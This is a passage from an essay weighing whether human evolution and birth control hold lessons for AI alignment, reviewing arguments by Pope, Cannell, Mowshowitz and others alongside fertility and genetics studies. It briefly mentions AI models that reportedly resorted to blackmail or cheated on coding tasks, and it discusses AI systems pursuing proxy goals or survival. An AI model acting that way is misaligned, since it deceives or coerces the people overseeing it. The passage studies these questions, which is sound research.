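TekhneMakre concedes that selection comes closer to favouring larger populations until a species fills its niche. Human technology has kept enlarging our niche. That may be why the success of individual people's genes and the growth of the species went together for so long, but they may not continue to.

### Lasting a long time

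Another argument measures success by persistence of any kind, not only the persistence of genes. In its broadest sense, natural selection favours whatever comes into existence and stays there. This includes genes that help their carriers survive and reproduce, memorable ideas, easily copied tools, and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. By this standard humanity may do extremely well, because it has a fair chance of spreading to other galaxies and lasting for an immense time. The essayist who makes this argument admits that people may destroy themselves first, and that a species obsessed with its own survival would probably do better. She still finds it striking that urges suited to 200,000 BC might carry people so far, since very few things could take over the universe.

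Several readers objected that this brings back the idea that selection works for the good of the group. The Price equation, the standard formula for how selection changes the average of a trait, has no term that rewards a population for existing. Another reader thought the standard too easy to meet, because humanity as a whole is an evolving population, so saying that it conforms to natural selection means almost nothing. On a loose enough definition, even a universe in which all activity has ceased would count as a great success because it lasts.

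Another reply is that staying in existence is useful for almost any purpose, so it isn't surprising that humans want to survive and spread. An AI with the wrong goal would want the same. The argument that humans still serve their genes would be reassuring if developers only wanted an AI to continue to exist, but an AI that is very good at surviving is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

### Whether fitness was ever the target

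The critic who accepted only the weak reading of the contraception argument also rejects its first premise, that evolution selected humans for fitness. On this view, selection acts on particular traits, and fitness measures how strongly it does so. In the critic's example, a breeder likes pale moths and mostly lets pale ones mate. Each copy of the pale variant then leaves 45 copies in the next generation's eggs and sperm, while each copy of the dark variant leaves 32.5. The pale variant has higher fitness, but it would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness rather than for paleness.

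In nature, the trait that selection favours can change and even reverse. Some bacteria make a toxin that kills their competitors and an antidote that protects them from it, and making each takes energy. While these bacteria are rare, the toxin benefits them by clearing away rivals. Once they have taken over, every survivor is immune, so making the toxin wastes energy and selection favours bacteria that make only the antidote. When none make the toxin any more, the antidote is a waste too, and selection removes it. A strain that makes both can then invade the defenceless population, and the cycle begins again. A designer who first rewarded toxin-making and then penalised it would not seem to have one fixed goal.

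The defender of the contraception argument replied that breeding and natural selection differ in the order of causes. A breeder picks a colour, and fitness follows from his choice. In the wild, the surroundings determine which moths survive and reproduce, and the colour follows from that. This seems right, and it applies to the bacteria too, since the strain that leaves more copies spreads at every stage of the cycle. The critic has a stronger point in saying that evolution never trained a mind directly on fitness. A program that learns Go is rewarded for winning throughout its training, whatever tactics work, but no human ancestor ever received a signal that tracked fitness itself.

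If selection favoured particular desires, such as to have sex, have children and protect them, then most people still have those desires. The critic takes this as weak evidence that an AI trained to care about people would keep caring about them as it became more capable.

This standard makes success too easy. Selection also favoured a taste for sugar, which people still have, so by the same reasoning someone who ruins their health with sweets is a success for selection. Developers usually want the result that a drive produced in training rather than the drive itself. The critic's optimism therefore applies to an AI that has really learned to care about people, and the argument in numbered steps gives reasons to doubt that developers can build one.

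### Choosing a yardstick

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of what to count.

| Yardstick | What it counts | How humans do |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | A person's inclusive fitness, compared with what he or she could have achieved | Mostly badly |
| Gene | A variant's share of the gene pool | Some variants gain what others lose |
| Species | The number of people alive | Very well so far |
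| Persistence | How long humanity, or whatever follows from it, lasts | Unknown |

Gene shares always add up to 100%, so humans as a whole can neither succeed nor fail by that measure. Individuals are judged harshly only because they are compared with what they could have done. Cannell thinks this comparison is irrelevant, because it makes no evolutionary difference whether an animal died young or chose not to breed. TekhneMakre replies that the difference shows what the animal was trying to do, which is what the contraception argument is about.

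Having few children could also serve a person's genes if those children did so well that they produced more grandchildren. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested this on about 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929. They used national registers to trace these people's descendants up to 2009. To measure each person's long-term fitness, they estimated how many more children each descendant would have, multiplied that by the descendant's relatedness to the person, and summed the results. Fitness rose with number of children in nearly a straight line, with no levelling off at the top, although the average person had only 1.7 children. The correlation between the two was 0.84. Small families did make descendants better educated and richer, but not more numerous. The study covers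 one group from one rich country with a strong welfare state, but it tests the idea directly and the result is clear.

Measuring success by species has a different weakness, because a species can score highly regardless of what its members want. One commenter proposed total body mass as the measure. Cattle are ahead of humans on that measure because humans breed them for food, not because of anything cattle want.

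For AI, the individual yardstick fits the question of what a trained system will aim at. Cannell is asking whether people will be able to live with the results, which calls for something like the species yardstick, and his standard for success is low. When a commenter guessed that the future would contain about 1% of the gene copies it could, Cannell declined to call that a failure. He said the richest people in the world have perhaps $100 billion out of a possible $100 trillion, and nobody thinks they have failed at being rich. He also noted that MIRI predicts the death of everyone, not a future that falls 99% short of the best one. That is a fair point against MIRI's conclusion, though most developers hope for more than human survival.

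By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre had stopped saying that humans are misaligned with evolution, because evolution doesn't plan or have long-term goals. TekhneMakre now calls humans "selection-misaligned", meaning that a process selected hard for one thing and produced a planner that pursues another. The new term avoids suggesting that people have betrayed someone, but doesn't change the warning about AI.

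### People who might really want to spread their genes

Cannell also says that evolution has produced some people who consciously pursue fitness, and that the genes behind this behaviour would become more common if other drives failed too often. He mentions old noble families that talked of bloodlines, and men who go to great lengths to donate sperm for little or no pay.

Sperm donation is a better test than contraception, because a man who passes it up loses descendants and saves almost nothing. A commenter on *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment*, an essay that shares some of Cannell's optimism, estimates that a man can increase his number of children by more than 10,000% by donating through clinics or arrangements made on Facebook. The largest known advantage of any gene variant in recent human evolution is about 5%, for the ability to digest milk as an adult. The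 commenter estimates that around 99.999% of men pass up the opportunity to donate, although Britain is short of donors.

These numbers exaggerate what men in general are giving up, because the gain is large only while few men try for it. If ten million men competed for ten thousand donor births a year (both figures are invented), each could expect one child every thousand years. Many countries also limit how many families a clinic may help with one donor's sperm. But if men wanted above all to spread their genes, clinics would be turning donors away, and instead they have a shortage. The commenter adds that a man with this goal would also talk his brothers and father into donating, live on a few dollars a day, and spend the rest of his lifetime income on paying women to bear his children. Money would then be the main limit on how many children he had. Rich men could have a great many this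 way, yet hardly any of them try.

A few men do have enormous numbers of children. TekhneMakre agrees that some of them probably count as pursuing fitness, including the most prolific donors and Donald Cline, an American fertility doctor who secretly used his own sperm to inseminate patients. Women who freely choose to have a dozen children may count as well. But people can have many children for other reasons, such as vanity, kindness, religious duty or a love of babies. Cannell gives Elon Musk as an example of someone heading for very high fitness without consciously aiming at it. TekhneMakre replies that a man in Musk's position who was aiming at it could have vastly more children.

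Among billions of people, there is almost certainly someone who understands inclusive fitness and wants to maximise it. So selection can produce an agent that pursues the criterion it was selected on. But such people are so rare that their existence gives no reason to expect that selection usually does so.

IVF is evidence of a desire for children that many more people share. The essay points out that its patients skip the pleasure of sex and try directly for a child, at considerable cost and pain. ESHRE's figures come to about five treatment cycles for each baby, so the desire must be strong. But it is a desire for a child rather than for fitness. A fitness-seeker would keep using a method that worked for as long as health and money allowed, whereas most patients want a family of ordinary size. Some use donated eggs or sperm, and so raise a child who carries none of one parent's genes. Other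 people adopt. Wanting a child is closer to fitness than wanting sex, and has tracked it better now that people can have sex and children separately, but it is also a proxy.

### Would selection spread such traits?

Cannell's prediction can come true only if family size depends partly on genes and the same genes remain an advantage for many generations. Researchers have known for over a century that people from large families tend to have more children themselves. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* cites early figures for the British upper classes, in which the correlation between a mother's number of children and her daughter's ranged from 0.04 to 0.21. Parents pass on habits and beliefs as well as genes, so twin studies try to separate the two by checking whether identical twins are more alike in family size than fraternal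 twins are.

Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, review twin, adoption and family studies from countries where birth rates have already fallen. In most of these studies, the heritability of family size (the share of the variation between people that genetic differences account for) is between 0.2 and 0.4. Among Danish twins, it was close to zero before birth rates began to fall and rose to as much as 0.4 or 0.5 during the decline. This makes sense if nearly everyone once had as many children as circumstances allowed, and differences in what people want began to matter only when they could choose how many to have.

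Collins and Page then replaced one assumption in the United Nations population forecasts, that birth rates in such countries settle around a long-term average. In their version, birth rates move towards the family size that the average child grows up in. This is larger than the average number of children per woman, because big families contain more children. With the distribution they use (a Poisson distribution), the gap is always exactly one child: if women average two children, the average child comes from a family of three. The change in the birth rate over each five-year step is then

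Δf = (h²/g)(θ − f) = (0.3/6) × 1 = 0.05

Here f is the average number of children per woman, θ is the family size of the average child, h² is the heritability and g is the number of five-year steps in a generation. Birth rates therefore rise by 0.3 children per generation, whatever level they start from. By 2100 the world average is 2.21 children per woman instead of 1.82, and the population is 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion.

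An endless rise is hard to believe. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, point out that developed countries have not experienced one over the past half-century. They compared how many children women born between 1950 and 1989 had by the age of 30. The number fell in 46 of 48 countries, most of them developing. It also fell in all 16 groups of Indian women, divided by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a town, so even groups with large families are having smaller ones.

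Arenberg and colleagues also show that a population can shrink even when women from large families tend to have large families themselves. In their example, one group of women has 1.2 daughters on average and the other has 0.33. Daughters in the first group take after their mothers 80% of the time, and daughters in the second group 75% of the time. A hundred women in the first group then have 120 daughters, but only 96 of these become like their mothers, and the other group's daughters don't make up the difference. In the long run, women with larger families make up about three-quarters of the population, but it still declines by a little over 1% each generation. As with gene A, the species yardstick and the relative one give different results.

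Culture can have the same effect. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled small families as a lifestyle that people pick up from parents and peers. According to the review *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, they assumed that 80% of people start with a latent preference for it. In the model, birth rates eventually recover because people who prefer large families have more children and pass the preference on, but rates can stay low if new lifestyles that favour small families keep appearing. The inheritance of family size may also be weakening in some places. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that in France the link between a woman's family size and her parents' roughly halved between the generation of the late 1920s and that of the 1960s.

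Geneticists can now look for selection more directly. They combine hundreds of thousands of small genetic differences into a polygenic score, which predicts a trait such as years of schooling, and check whether people with high scores have more or fewer children. Kong, Frigge and colleagues did this for 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975 in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (2017). Women with scores one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, and men had 0.054 fewer. The average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade, a rate at which it would take about a thousand years to fall by one standard deviation. The score misses most of the genetic component of schooling, and Kong and colleagues think the full component could be changing two or three times as fast.

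Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953 show a similar pattern. Beauchamp (2016), in *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States*, estimates that selection is lowering schooling by about a month and a half per generation, a tiny effect compared with the actual increase in schooling over the same period. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, tested 33 scores in 409,629 British people of European ancestry and found that those predicting higher earnings, education and health were associated with having fewer children. However, *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* reports conflicting results for income and education and a lack of data on African and Asian populations.

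Natural selection is still acting on humans, but the way people live changes faster. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (2025) notes that selection strongly favours women who have children early, yet during the second half of the twentieth century women in Europe and the United States started having them much later.

It is also doubtful that selection is spreading the pursuit of fitness. In Iceland, the association between the score and family size disappeared when Kong and colleagues left out children born to women under 22 and men under 23. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui found that the pattern reversed among older parents. A fitness-seeker would probably start young, but so would someone who adores babies or someone careless with contraception, and selection would favour all three alike. One of Cannell's commenters expected it to favour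 men who forget to use condoms. Given enough time, selection may well produce people who have more children, but most likely by adjusting the drives people already have.

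## The case that natural selection is too unlike AI training

Soares and Cannell disagree about how well humans serve their genes, but both draw conclusions about AI from the human case. Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, thinks nobody should draw such conclusions. In an online comment, he says that inferring things about machine learning from biological evolution is only slightly less absurd than inferring things about cheesy humour from dairy products. People call both processes optimisation, but he thinks AI training lacks the features that explain evolution's results.

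His objection covers both why human abilities grew so fast and why people don't aim at genetic fitness. Soares's prediction of a "sharp left turn" covers both questions, but only the one about goals is relevant to contraception.

### Genomes, brains and networks

*Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (Pope, 2022) mainly argues that natural selection acted on genomes and never directly on human values. A genome sets up a brain that can learn, together with circuits that make some experiences rewarding, and a person's values come from what that brain learns. Once you know someone's learning machinery, reward circuits and surroundings, you can learn nothing more about what they will value from how the machinery evolved.

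Gradient descent has no such intermediate stage, because it adjusts the network that will do the thinking. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize, make the same point against Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They compare natural selection to a procedure that trains a second procedure, which then trains the network. It would not be surprising if the first procedure's objective were a poor guide to the network's quirks, but they argue that this is no reason to expect the same difficulty when developers train the network themselves and know both the objective and the data.

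Steven Byrnes had already proposed a different mapping between biology and AI in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). His example is a program that learns to play Pac-Man.

| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code for training and running the program |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training the program |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained program |

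The table omits natural selection because engineers have taken its place. Byrnes expected them to write the learning algorithm for a human-level AI themselves, much as the Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds without re-running the evolution of wings. He was arguing against the view that an automated search would find the AI, that the search would do the real design work while people puzzled over the result, and that the finished AI could think without the search still running.

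Large language models fit that picture better than Byrnes expected. Gradient descent finds them, their developers can't explain most of what happens inside them, and they generally answer questions with their weights fixed. His table applies to them too, since people write the training code and the training does the learning. Byrnes says he has no idea which of the two paths would make safe AI easier, and he expects very difficult problems with learned goals on both, so his argument isn't a case that AI will be safe.

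### Why human abilities grew so fast

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the rise of human abilities to culture. When other animals die, what they have learned is lost, and only a slight change in which genes are common carries over. Humans pass some of what they learn to the next generation through culture, so learning can build up over centuries.

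He estimates how much difference this made. Suppose a brain makes two small updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years. Then one brain makes

2 × 31.5 million seconds × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

per generation, which he gives as about 1.2 billion. Selection makes one update in the same time. If only 1 part in 10,000 of the learning gets into the culture, that still leaves about 126,000 updates to selection's one, so culture moves roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

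The estimate treats one brain update as worth one generation of selection, which he thinks is conservative, and the share that gets passed on is a guess. If that share were 1 part in 10 million, culture would be only about 126 times faster. Culture would be slower than genes only if the share were below about one in a billion, so the conclusion that culture is faster is much more secure than the estimate of how much faster.

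Pope concludes that AI developers have no comparable store of wasted learning to draw on, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of running billions of short ones and throwing the results away. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* compares this large run to a single continuous lifetime. Pope mentions an experimental method that used 10 to 40 times more computing power in its inner loop of learning than in its outer one, but later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop.

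Pope doesn't rule out sudden progress from AI systems that do AI research, which has since begun, or from systems that gather their own training data. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that these look very much like what humans did when they started teaching each other. If an AI could do a human researcher's work, at an AI's speed and in many copies, he would expect progress to speed up by orders of magnitude, and he would call that a sharp enough turn.

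Another critic doubts this account of how human culture began. Animals pass things on in many ways besides genes, including teaching, imitation and the dams that beavers leave to their young. In certain areas of a monkey's brain, about 10% of the neurons respond both when it performs an action and when it sees another do the same, which may help monkeys imitate. The critic asks why, if passing on knowledge was so valuable and monkeys already had a way to do it, no animal exploited it for so long. The critic suspects that human culture began as a second kind of evolution, in which ideas compete and spread, and that it may have started with something like a lucky discovery. If so, AI might stumble on something similar, but we don't understand how human culture began well enough to say.

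A reader defended Pope by arguing that these channels are much weaker than speech. A young monkey can copy an action without learning why it works, and beavers don't improve the dam design from one generation to the next. That seems right, but it doesn't explain what started culture.

The way people use AI now also wastes some learning. What a language model works out in one conversation is unavailable in the next unless somebody saves the result and supplies it again or trains a model on it. This resembles the animal that dies with its knowledge, though the loss is far smaller than Pope's billion updates.

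None of this shows what people would do with their abilities once they had them. However long it took to get from the first stone tools to the contraceptive pill, one could still ask why people who understood reproduction chose to prevent it.

### Two training runs

Pope objects to the common description of humans as a system that evolution trained on the savannah and then released into the modern world, where it misbehaved. Nobody alive today learned anything on the savannah. Every brain starts learning afresh and keeps learning for life, so ancient and modern humans are two separate training runs. In machine-learning terms, someone trained a system on one set of data, trained a fresh copy on different data, and found that the two behaved differently. That result is expected, and it isn't evidence about how one trained system will behave when its situation changes.

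The argument is persuasive about anything that depends heavily on upbringing, such as how many children seems normal, but it is weaker for contraception itself. When the pill went on sale in 1960, many of the women who began taking it had grown up without it. They already wanted sex without another pregnancy, and the pill let them have it. Their upbringing was one training run, and the pill was a new situation that came after it, which is the kind of case Pope says the human example doesn't provide.

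He could fairly reply that the case supports him in another way. These women kept their values when a powerful technology arrived, and it only helped them act on those values. If an AI's values were good before it gained new powers, the same pattern would be reassuring.

Modern children also inherit, through their genomes, reward circuits from the old environment, such as those behind the taste for sugar. In Byrnes's table those circuits belong with the training code. The parallel in AI would be engineers who write a reward that works in the situations they have in mind and then leave it in place when the situation changes. Byrnes has since retold human evolution along these lines, with a designer who sets people up and then goes away for 100,000 years.

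Mowshowitz accepts, for the sake of argument, that every human is a fresh training run, but is not reassured by it. It would mean that a system's goals depend on the details of its data and training. Developers will keep training more capable systems on new data with new methods, so success with one system might not carry over to the next. Pope found this baffling, because an AI's goals have to come from its training and developers choose that training. Developers do have that control, and natural selection had nothing like it, but it helps them shape goals only to the extent that they can tell which data produce which goals.

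### A goal that nobody could have had

Selection can favour a trait only if some individuals have more of it than others. No ancestral human had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so none of them could want it more than their neighbours did. Pope concludes that evolution had almost no chance of producing people who valued fitness, regardless of how hard it is in general to give a learning system a chosen goal. To explain why, he quotes a message from a fellow researcher, Alex Turner, who suggests that if reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, a person who never thinks about fitness can never come to value it.

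Hubinger and colleagues made a related argument in 2019, that a brain that aimed at fitness would have needed an inborn model of DNA and of what affects fitness, and the genome would have had to specify that model. The genome needs much less information to specify drives connected to food and pain because the senses already register both.

An AI system, by contrast, is exposed to human values throughout its training data. Its developers can also penalise things that selection couldn't. Yudkowsky had cited the human love of ice cream as an unintended result of evolution. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Pope replies that the ancestral environment had no ice cream, so selection couldn't act against a taste for it. Developers who see an AI develop an unwanted taste can train against it.

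This explains well why people don't have inclusive fitness as an inborn goal. It doesn't fully explain contraception, because our ancestors knew what children and grandchildren were, and some presumably wanted more than others did. Selection could have favoured an overwhelming desire for as many descendants as possible. Most people don't have this desire, even though it would have matched fitness much more closely than the sex drive does. The most likely reason is that it would have added little. When people could not easily separate sex from pregnancy, lust and a fondness for babies already led to about as many children as they could raise.

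Training can stop short in the same way. The maze agent that seeks red things may be able to recognise doors, but it already gets the highest score, so training does not push it to seek doors instead. Ancestral humans could not acquire the goal of inclusive fitness because they had no concept of it. A system that has the right concept can acquire the right goal, but it may not. Experiments on AI are needed to find out whether an AI that understands the intended goal will adopt it.

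### How people come to care about things

Pope thinks anyone who wants a biological comparison should look at childhood learning. Learning directly changes the brain connections that produce thought, as gradient descent directly changes a neural network's parameters. Researchers can also study billions of people with slightly different brains and upbringings, whereas humans evolved only once and nobody can observe that process now. In 2022 he gave about 60% of the weight to human learning, 4% to evolution and 36% to everything else, including economics and results from machine learning. He later said he had moved a good deal of weight towards machine learning.

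By this comparison, too, a mind doesn't simply pursue whatever trained it. Most people would not press a button that stimulated their brain's reward circuits as strongly as possible but killed someone they love, although pressing it would maximise the signal that shaped their values. Pope accepts that humans are misaligned with reward in this way, but he is encouraged that their values are still obviously related to what they found rewarding. For example, someone who grew up loving dogs would not get rid of all the dogs if given enormous power.

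Pope's research programme, shard theory, studies how such values form and how developers might guide a similar process in AI. One argument for it is that people come to care about diamonds, or about a particular husband or wife, even though no gene contains a description of either. Whatever explains this might show developers how to make an AI care about a thing in the world. People also vary widely in how much they care about others. Selecting the kindest person out of a thousand takes only about ten yes-or-no choices, each halving the group (2¹⁰ is 1,024), which suggests that there is plenty of room to strengthen whatever produces kindness.

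Sceptics answered that people are kind to one another partly because they have roughly equal power, and that humans often treat animals badly. Supporters of the programme pointed to parents, who have nearly complete power over small children and mostly love them. Parental love is a good example of kindness towards the weak, but natural selection gave parents instincts for it, and nobody yet knows how to write the equivalent into a training program.

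Contraception raises a more awkward objection. Before it was effective, people seemed to value sex and children as one bundle. Once they could separate the two, many kept having sex and had fewer children. Looking back, we say that they kept their true values, but a survey beforehand would probably have found mixed answers about what those values were. Similarly, developers might approve of everything an AI does until new technology separates two things that had always gone together, and then find that the AI cared about only one of them. A defender of the programme replied that the desires for sex and for children had different histories in people's lives and were never one value. That is probably true, but other people could not easily have known this before contraception arrived.

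Barnett and colleagues are more confident than Pope about what upbringing can do. They say that if you raise someone in a culture where everybody thinks it immoral to lend money at interest, you can reliably predict that the person will think so too. They conclude that "You do get what you train for." That prediction depends largely on everybody in the culture agreeing. Many people who grew up in the Catholic Church learned that contraception is wrong and use it anyway.

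### The same mathematics on a different object

Several writers have tried to settle whether selection and gradient descent are really so different by doing the mathematics. One derivation treats a genome as a list of numbers, x, and lets f(x) be its fitness. The simplest case has one parent that leaves an exact copy of itself and a copy with a small random mutation δ, and only one of the two survives to reproduce. The mutant's chance of surviving is one-half, plus a little more if the mutation raises fitness:

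P(mutant survives) ≈ ½ + s(∇f · δ)

Here ∇f is the gradient, the direction in which fitness rises fastest, and s is the strength of selection. If mutations in opposite directions are equally likely, the one-half part cancels out on average. What remains is an average step of

E[Δx] ≈ s v ∇f

where v measures the typical size of a mutation. So on average, selection moves the genome straight up the slope of fitness. If the slope is twice as steep, the average step is twice as long. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of the method in machine learning, also takes noisy steps that on average follow a slope. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, report an equivalence of this kind for programs modelled on natural evolution.

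The derivation holds only if what counts as fit never changes, mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, and, in the basic version, each parent reproduces alone. Real selection breaks all of these conditions. A critic of the proof added that the noise in selection has a different pattern from the noise in gradient descent, and that almost any method that uses only the local slope would count as equivalent by the proof's standard. In practice, a random mutation in a network with billions of parameters points almost entirely in useless directions, whereas gradient descent calculates the useful one.

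The result undermines the idea that selection is a fundamentally different kind of search because it is blind. But it doesn't answer Pope's objection that a genome isn't a mind, because in the proof selection adjusts a genome. The proof's author agrees that a genome is more like the settings of a training program than a finished set of thoughts.

As Pope argues, direct access to every number in a network gives developers much finer control, but only when their data separate two goals. When the data don't, as in the maze with only red doors, step 3 of the argument from contraception applies to gradient descent as well as to natural selection.

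### The exploding cars

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope offers a parable for people who accept his account of evolution but still want to learn from it. Someone warns engineers who are trying to build reliable cars that their cars may explode, because cars from an earlier company, EVO-Inc., sometimes did. The engineers investigate and find that insane space clowns ran EVO-Inc. and used landmines as hubcaps, so they can learn nothing about their own cars from the explosions. The landmines stand for a process that gives an inner learner billions of times more optimising power than the outer one, gives it a goal that leaves out what the designer wanted, and never supervises it.

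Mowshowitz objects to the rule behind the parable because, if we discarded every historical case whose mechanism we understood and could not find in AI, we would have to discard nearly all of them. He adds that learning that a major carmaker had been fitting landmines would tell him something about how far to trust carmakers. He also asks us to imagine that civilisation had developed slowly and steadily over millions of years, and that people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. He argues that we would surely be less worried about AI in that world, so the fact that we don't live in it must give us at least some reason to worry more.

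Pope replied that such a world is close to impossible. Probability theory shows how both of them can have a point. Take the question of goals, and suppose you think it equally likely that minds built by selection generally end up with the wrong goals or that they don't. If there is such a general tendency, people were bound to end up not caring about fitness. If there isn't, the peculiarities of evolution might have produced the same result anyway, say with probability 0.95. Then the chance that the tendency is real, given what we know about humans, is

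0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51

and the human example has taught us almost nothing. With 0.2 in place of 0.95, the answer is 0.83. In both cases a world full of fitness-seekers would have refuted the general tendency, as Mowshowitz's test requires. But if that world was never likely, we learn little from not living in it.

The dispute is about how completely the peculiarities of evolution explain the result. A partial explanation should weaken the evidence without removing it. Our ancestors' lack of a concept of fitness explains a lot. Their lack of a desire for as many descendants as possible is harder to attribute to evolution alone, since selection had something to act on in that case. If the right figure is about 0.7, the answer is 0.59, which is a small reason for concern.

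### An analogy in place of tests

Barnett and colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares use the analogy in place of evidence, which would be a problem even if the analogy were sound. By their count, the book's chapter arguing for misaligned goals devotes about 800 words to a dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 to an imaginary AI company, and cites effectively no research on real systems. The book's online appendix lists some real incidents, such as models that resorted to blackmail or cheated on coding tasks, but Barnett and colleagues regard these as rare, and as human failings rather than signs of alien drives. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* similarly argues that even poor evidence from AI itself is much better than evidence from evolution.

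Some readers thought this unfair, because the behaviour that worries Yudkowsky and Soares might appear only in systems far more capable than today's. Another reader pointed out that a single human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, so finding that an AI's failings are human ones isn't very reassuring.

Barnett and colleagues, though, are asking only for a theory that predicts something about the systems that come before a hostile superintelligence, which is reasonable. Their own case that you get what you train for has the same weakness, since the moneylending example is an analogy with upbringing. Both sides could test their claims by training a real network in a maze with red doors and then changing the colour of the doors.

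## Did birth control or changing wants lower birth rates?

The second step in the argument from contraception is the historical claim that as people learned how their bodies work, they used much of that knowledge to have sex without having children. Soares draws a lesson from this history and Pope refuses to, but neither says much about whether it happened that way. Demographers and economists have studied the question closely, because governments want to know whether birth rates fall when contraceptives become easier to get. Their evidence supports only part of the claim. Birth rates fell in some countries long before anyone understood conception, and when economists offered free contraceptives to thousands of women in Burkina Faso, births hardly changed.

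### Birth control before biology

People have long known that sex leads to children and that a man can usually prevent pregnancy by withdrawing. In Genesis, Onan has to father a child with his brother's widow. The child would count as his brother's, so Onan sleeps with her but spills his semen on the ground. An Egyptian medical papyrus from about 1550 BC gives a recipe for a vaginal plug of acacia, dates and honey. Soranus, a Greek physician of the second century AD, advised women to hold their breath when the man ejaculated, then squat and sneeze.

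French couples began having fewer children in the late eighteenth century, about a hundred years before most other Europeans, without any new method of contraception. This was the first lasting fall in a national birth rate, and couples probably relied mainly on withdrawal, the method Onan uses in the Bible. In 1778 the writer Jean-Baptiste Moheau complained that "fatal secrets" unknown to any other animal had reached the villages, where people were cheating nature. Historians still disagree about why the French wanted smaller families so early. Possible reasons include the Church's loss of authority and the division of land among heirs.

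Withdrawal is unreliable, yet it can prevent a great many births. About 85 in 100 couples who use nothing conceive within a year, compared with about 20 in 100 who rely on withdrawal. The average wait for a pregnancy is then roughly half a year without it and five years with it. Suppose that pregnancy and breastfeeding together rule out another conception for two years, and that a wife is fertile for twenty years of marriage. Without withdrawal she would have about

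20 / (0.5 + 2) = 8 children

and with it about

20 / (5 + 2) ≈ 3 children.

Real figures would be lower, since fertility declines with age and some pregnancies end in miscarriage. But a couple who wanted three children rather than eight could get close to that number without knowing anything about eggs or hormones.

Couples could also marry late, as many northern Europeans did. In the early nineteenth century, six European countries averaged about 31 births a year per 1,000 people. Pritchett points out in *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies* (1994) that this was about the same as in lower-middle-income countries in 1990, and well below the 38 per 1,000 in the poorest countries. These rates depend partly on how many young adults a country has, so the comparison is rough.

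The science came later and was slow to help. Karl Ernst von Baer discovered the mammalian egg in 1827, and manufacturers began making condoms from vulcanised rubber in the 1850s. Many nineteenth-century doctors compared menstruation to an animal's heat and concluded that the middle of the month was safe, when it is in fact around the time conception is most likely. Couples who trusted them were like the misinformed pleasure-seeker in the worked example. In the 1920s Kyusaku Ogino in Japan and Hermann Knaus in Austria independently worked out that ovulation comes about two weeks before the next period. Ogino wanted to help infertile women conceive, but within a few years a Dutch Catholic doctor, Johannes Smulders, had used the discovery to develop a method of avoiding pregnancy.

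Most of the decline in American and western European birth rates happened before the Pill went on sale in 1960. White American women averaged about seven children in 1800, and American women averaged little more than two in the mid-1930s. The average then rose to about 3.7 in the late 1950s, although couples had better contraceptives than their parents had used. It was falling again before the Pill became available.

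So the order of events doesn't fit the idea that birth rates fell because people learned how to prevent pregnancy. Couples had known the one fact they needed for thousands of years, and large families remained normal for most of that time. In France, more couples began to want to use it. Similarly, an AI system could always have been able to pursue its proxy at the expense of the target, but start doing so only when its circumstances changed. Developers who watched only for new abilities would miss this.

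### What women say they want

Couples need some method to prevent births, so contraceptive use and birth rates are closely linked everywhere, but this link does little to explain why birth rates fall. In Indonesia, births fell by a quarter between 1982 and 1987. According to a study by Gertler and Molyneaux that Pritchett summarises, rising contraceptive use accounted for 75% of the fall, but extra clinics, field workers and supplies accounted for only 4% to 8%. Most of the new users had apparently come to want contraception for other reasons.

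Pritchett, an economist then at the World Bank, looked for the same pattern across developing countries. He started with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she gave birth at each age as often as women of that age currently do. He compared this with a "desired" rate, which leaves out births beyond the number each woman said she wanted. In 57 national surveys, differences in the desired rate accounted for 92% of the differences in the actual rate. Where women wanted one more child, they had about 0.93 more. In Cameroon in 1978, the desired rate was 6.1 and the actual rate was 6.4. In Sri Lanka in 1987, they were 2.2 and 2.6.

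The 92% figure overstates the link. The desired rate is actual births minus unwanted ones, so the two numbers overlap heavily. The average number of children that women call ideal doesn't have this flaw, and it accounted for only about 65% of the differences. Pritchett attributes the lower figure to measurement error. Still, 65% is a lot for one survey question to account for across such different countries.

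He worried more that mothers would be reluctant to call a living child unwanted, which would make every family look planned. So he also estimated desired fertility from a question about the future, using how many women with two, four or six children wanted no more. The result barely changed, as a difference of one wanted child was still associated with 0.91 more births.

Seventeen of the countries had two rounds of surveys, seven to twelve years apart. On average, women's actual fertility fell by 1.08 children between the rounds, and their desired fertility fell by 1.32. If easier access to contraception had been driving the decline, the gap between actual and desired fertility should have narrowed, but it widened in 11 of the 17 countries. Presumably desired fertility fell first, and actual fertility took some time to follow.

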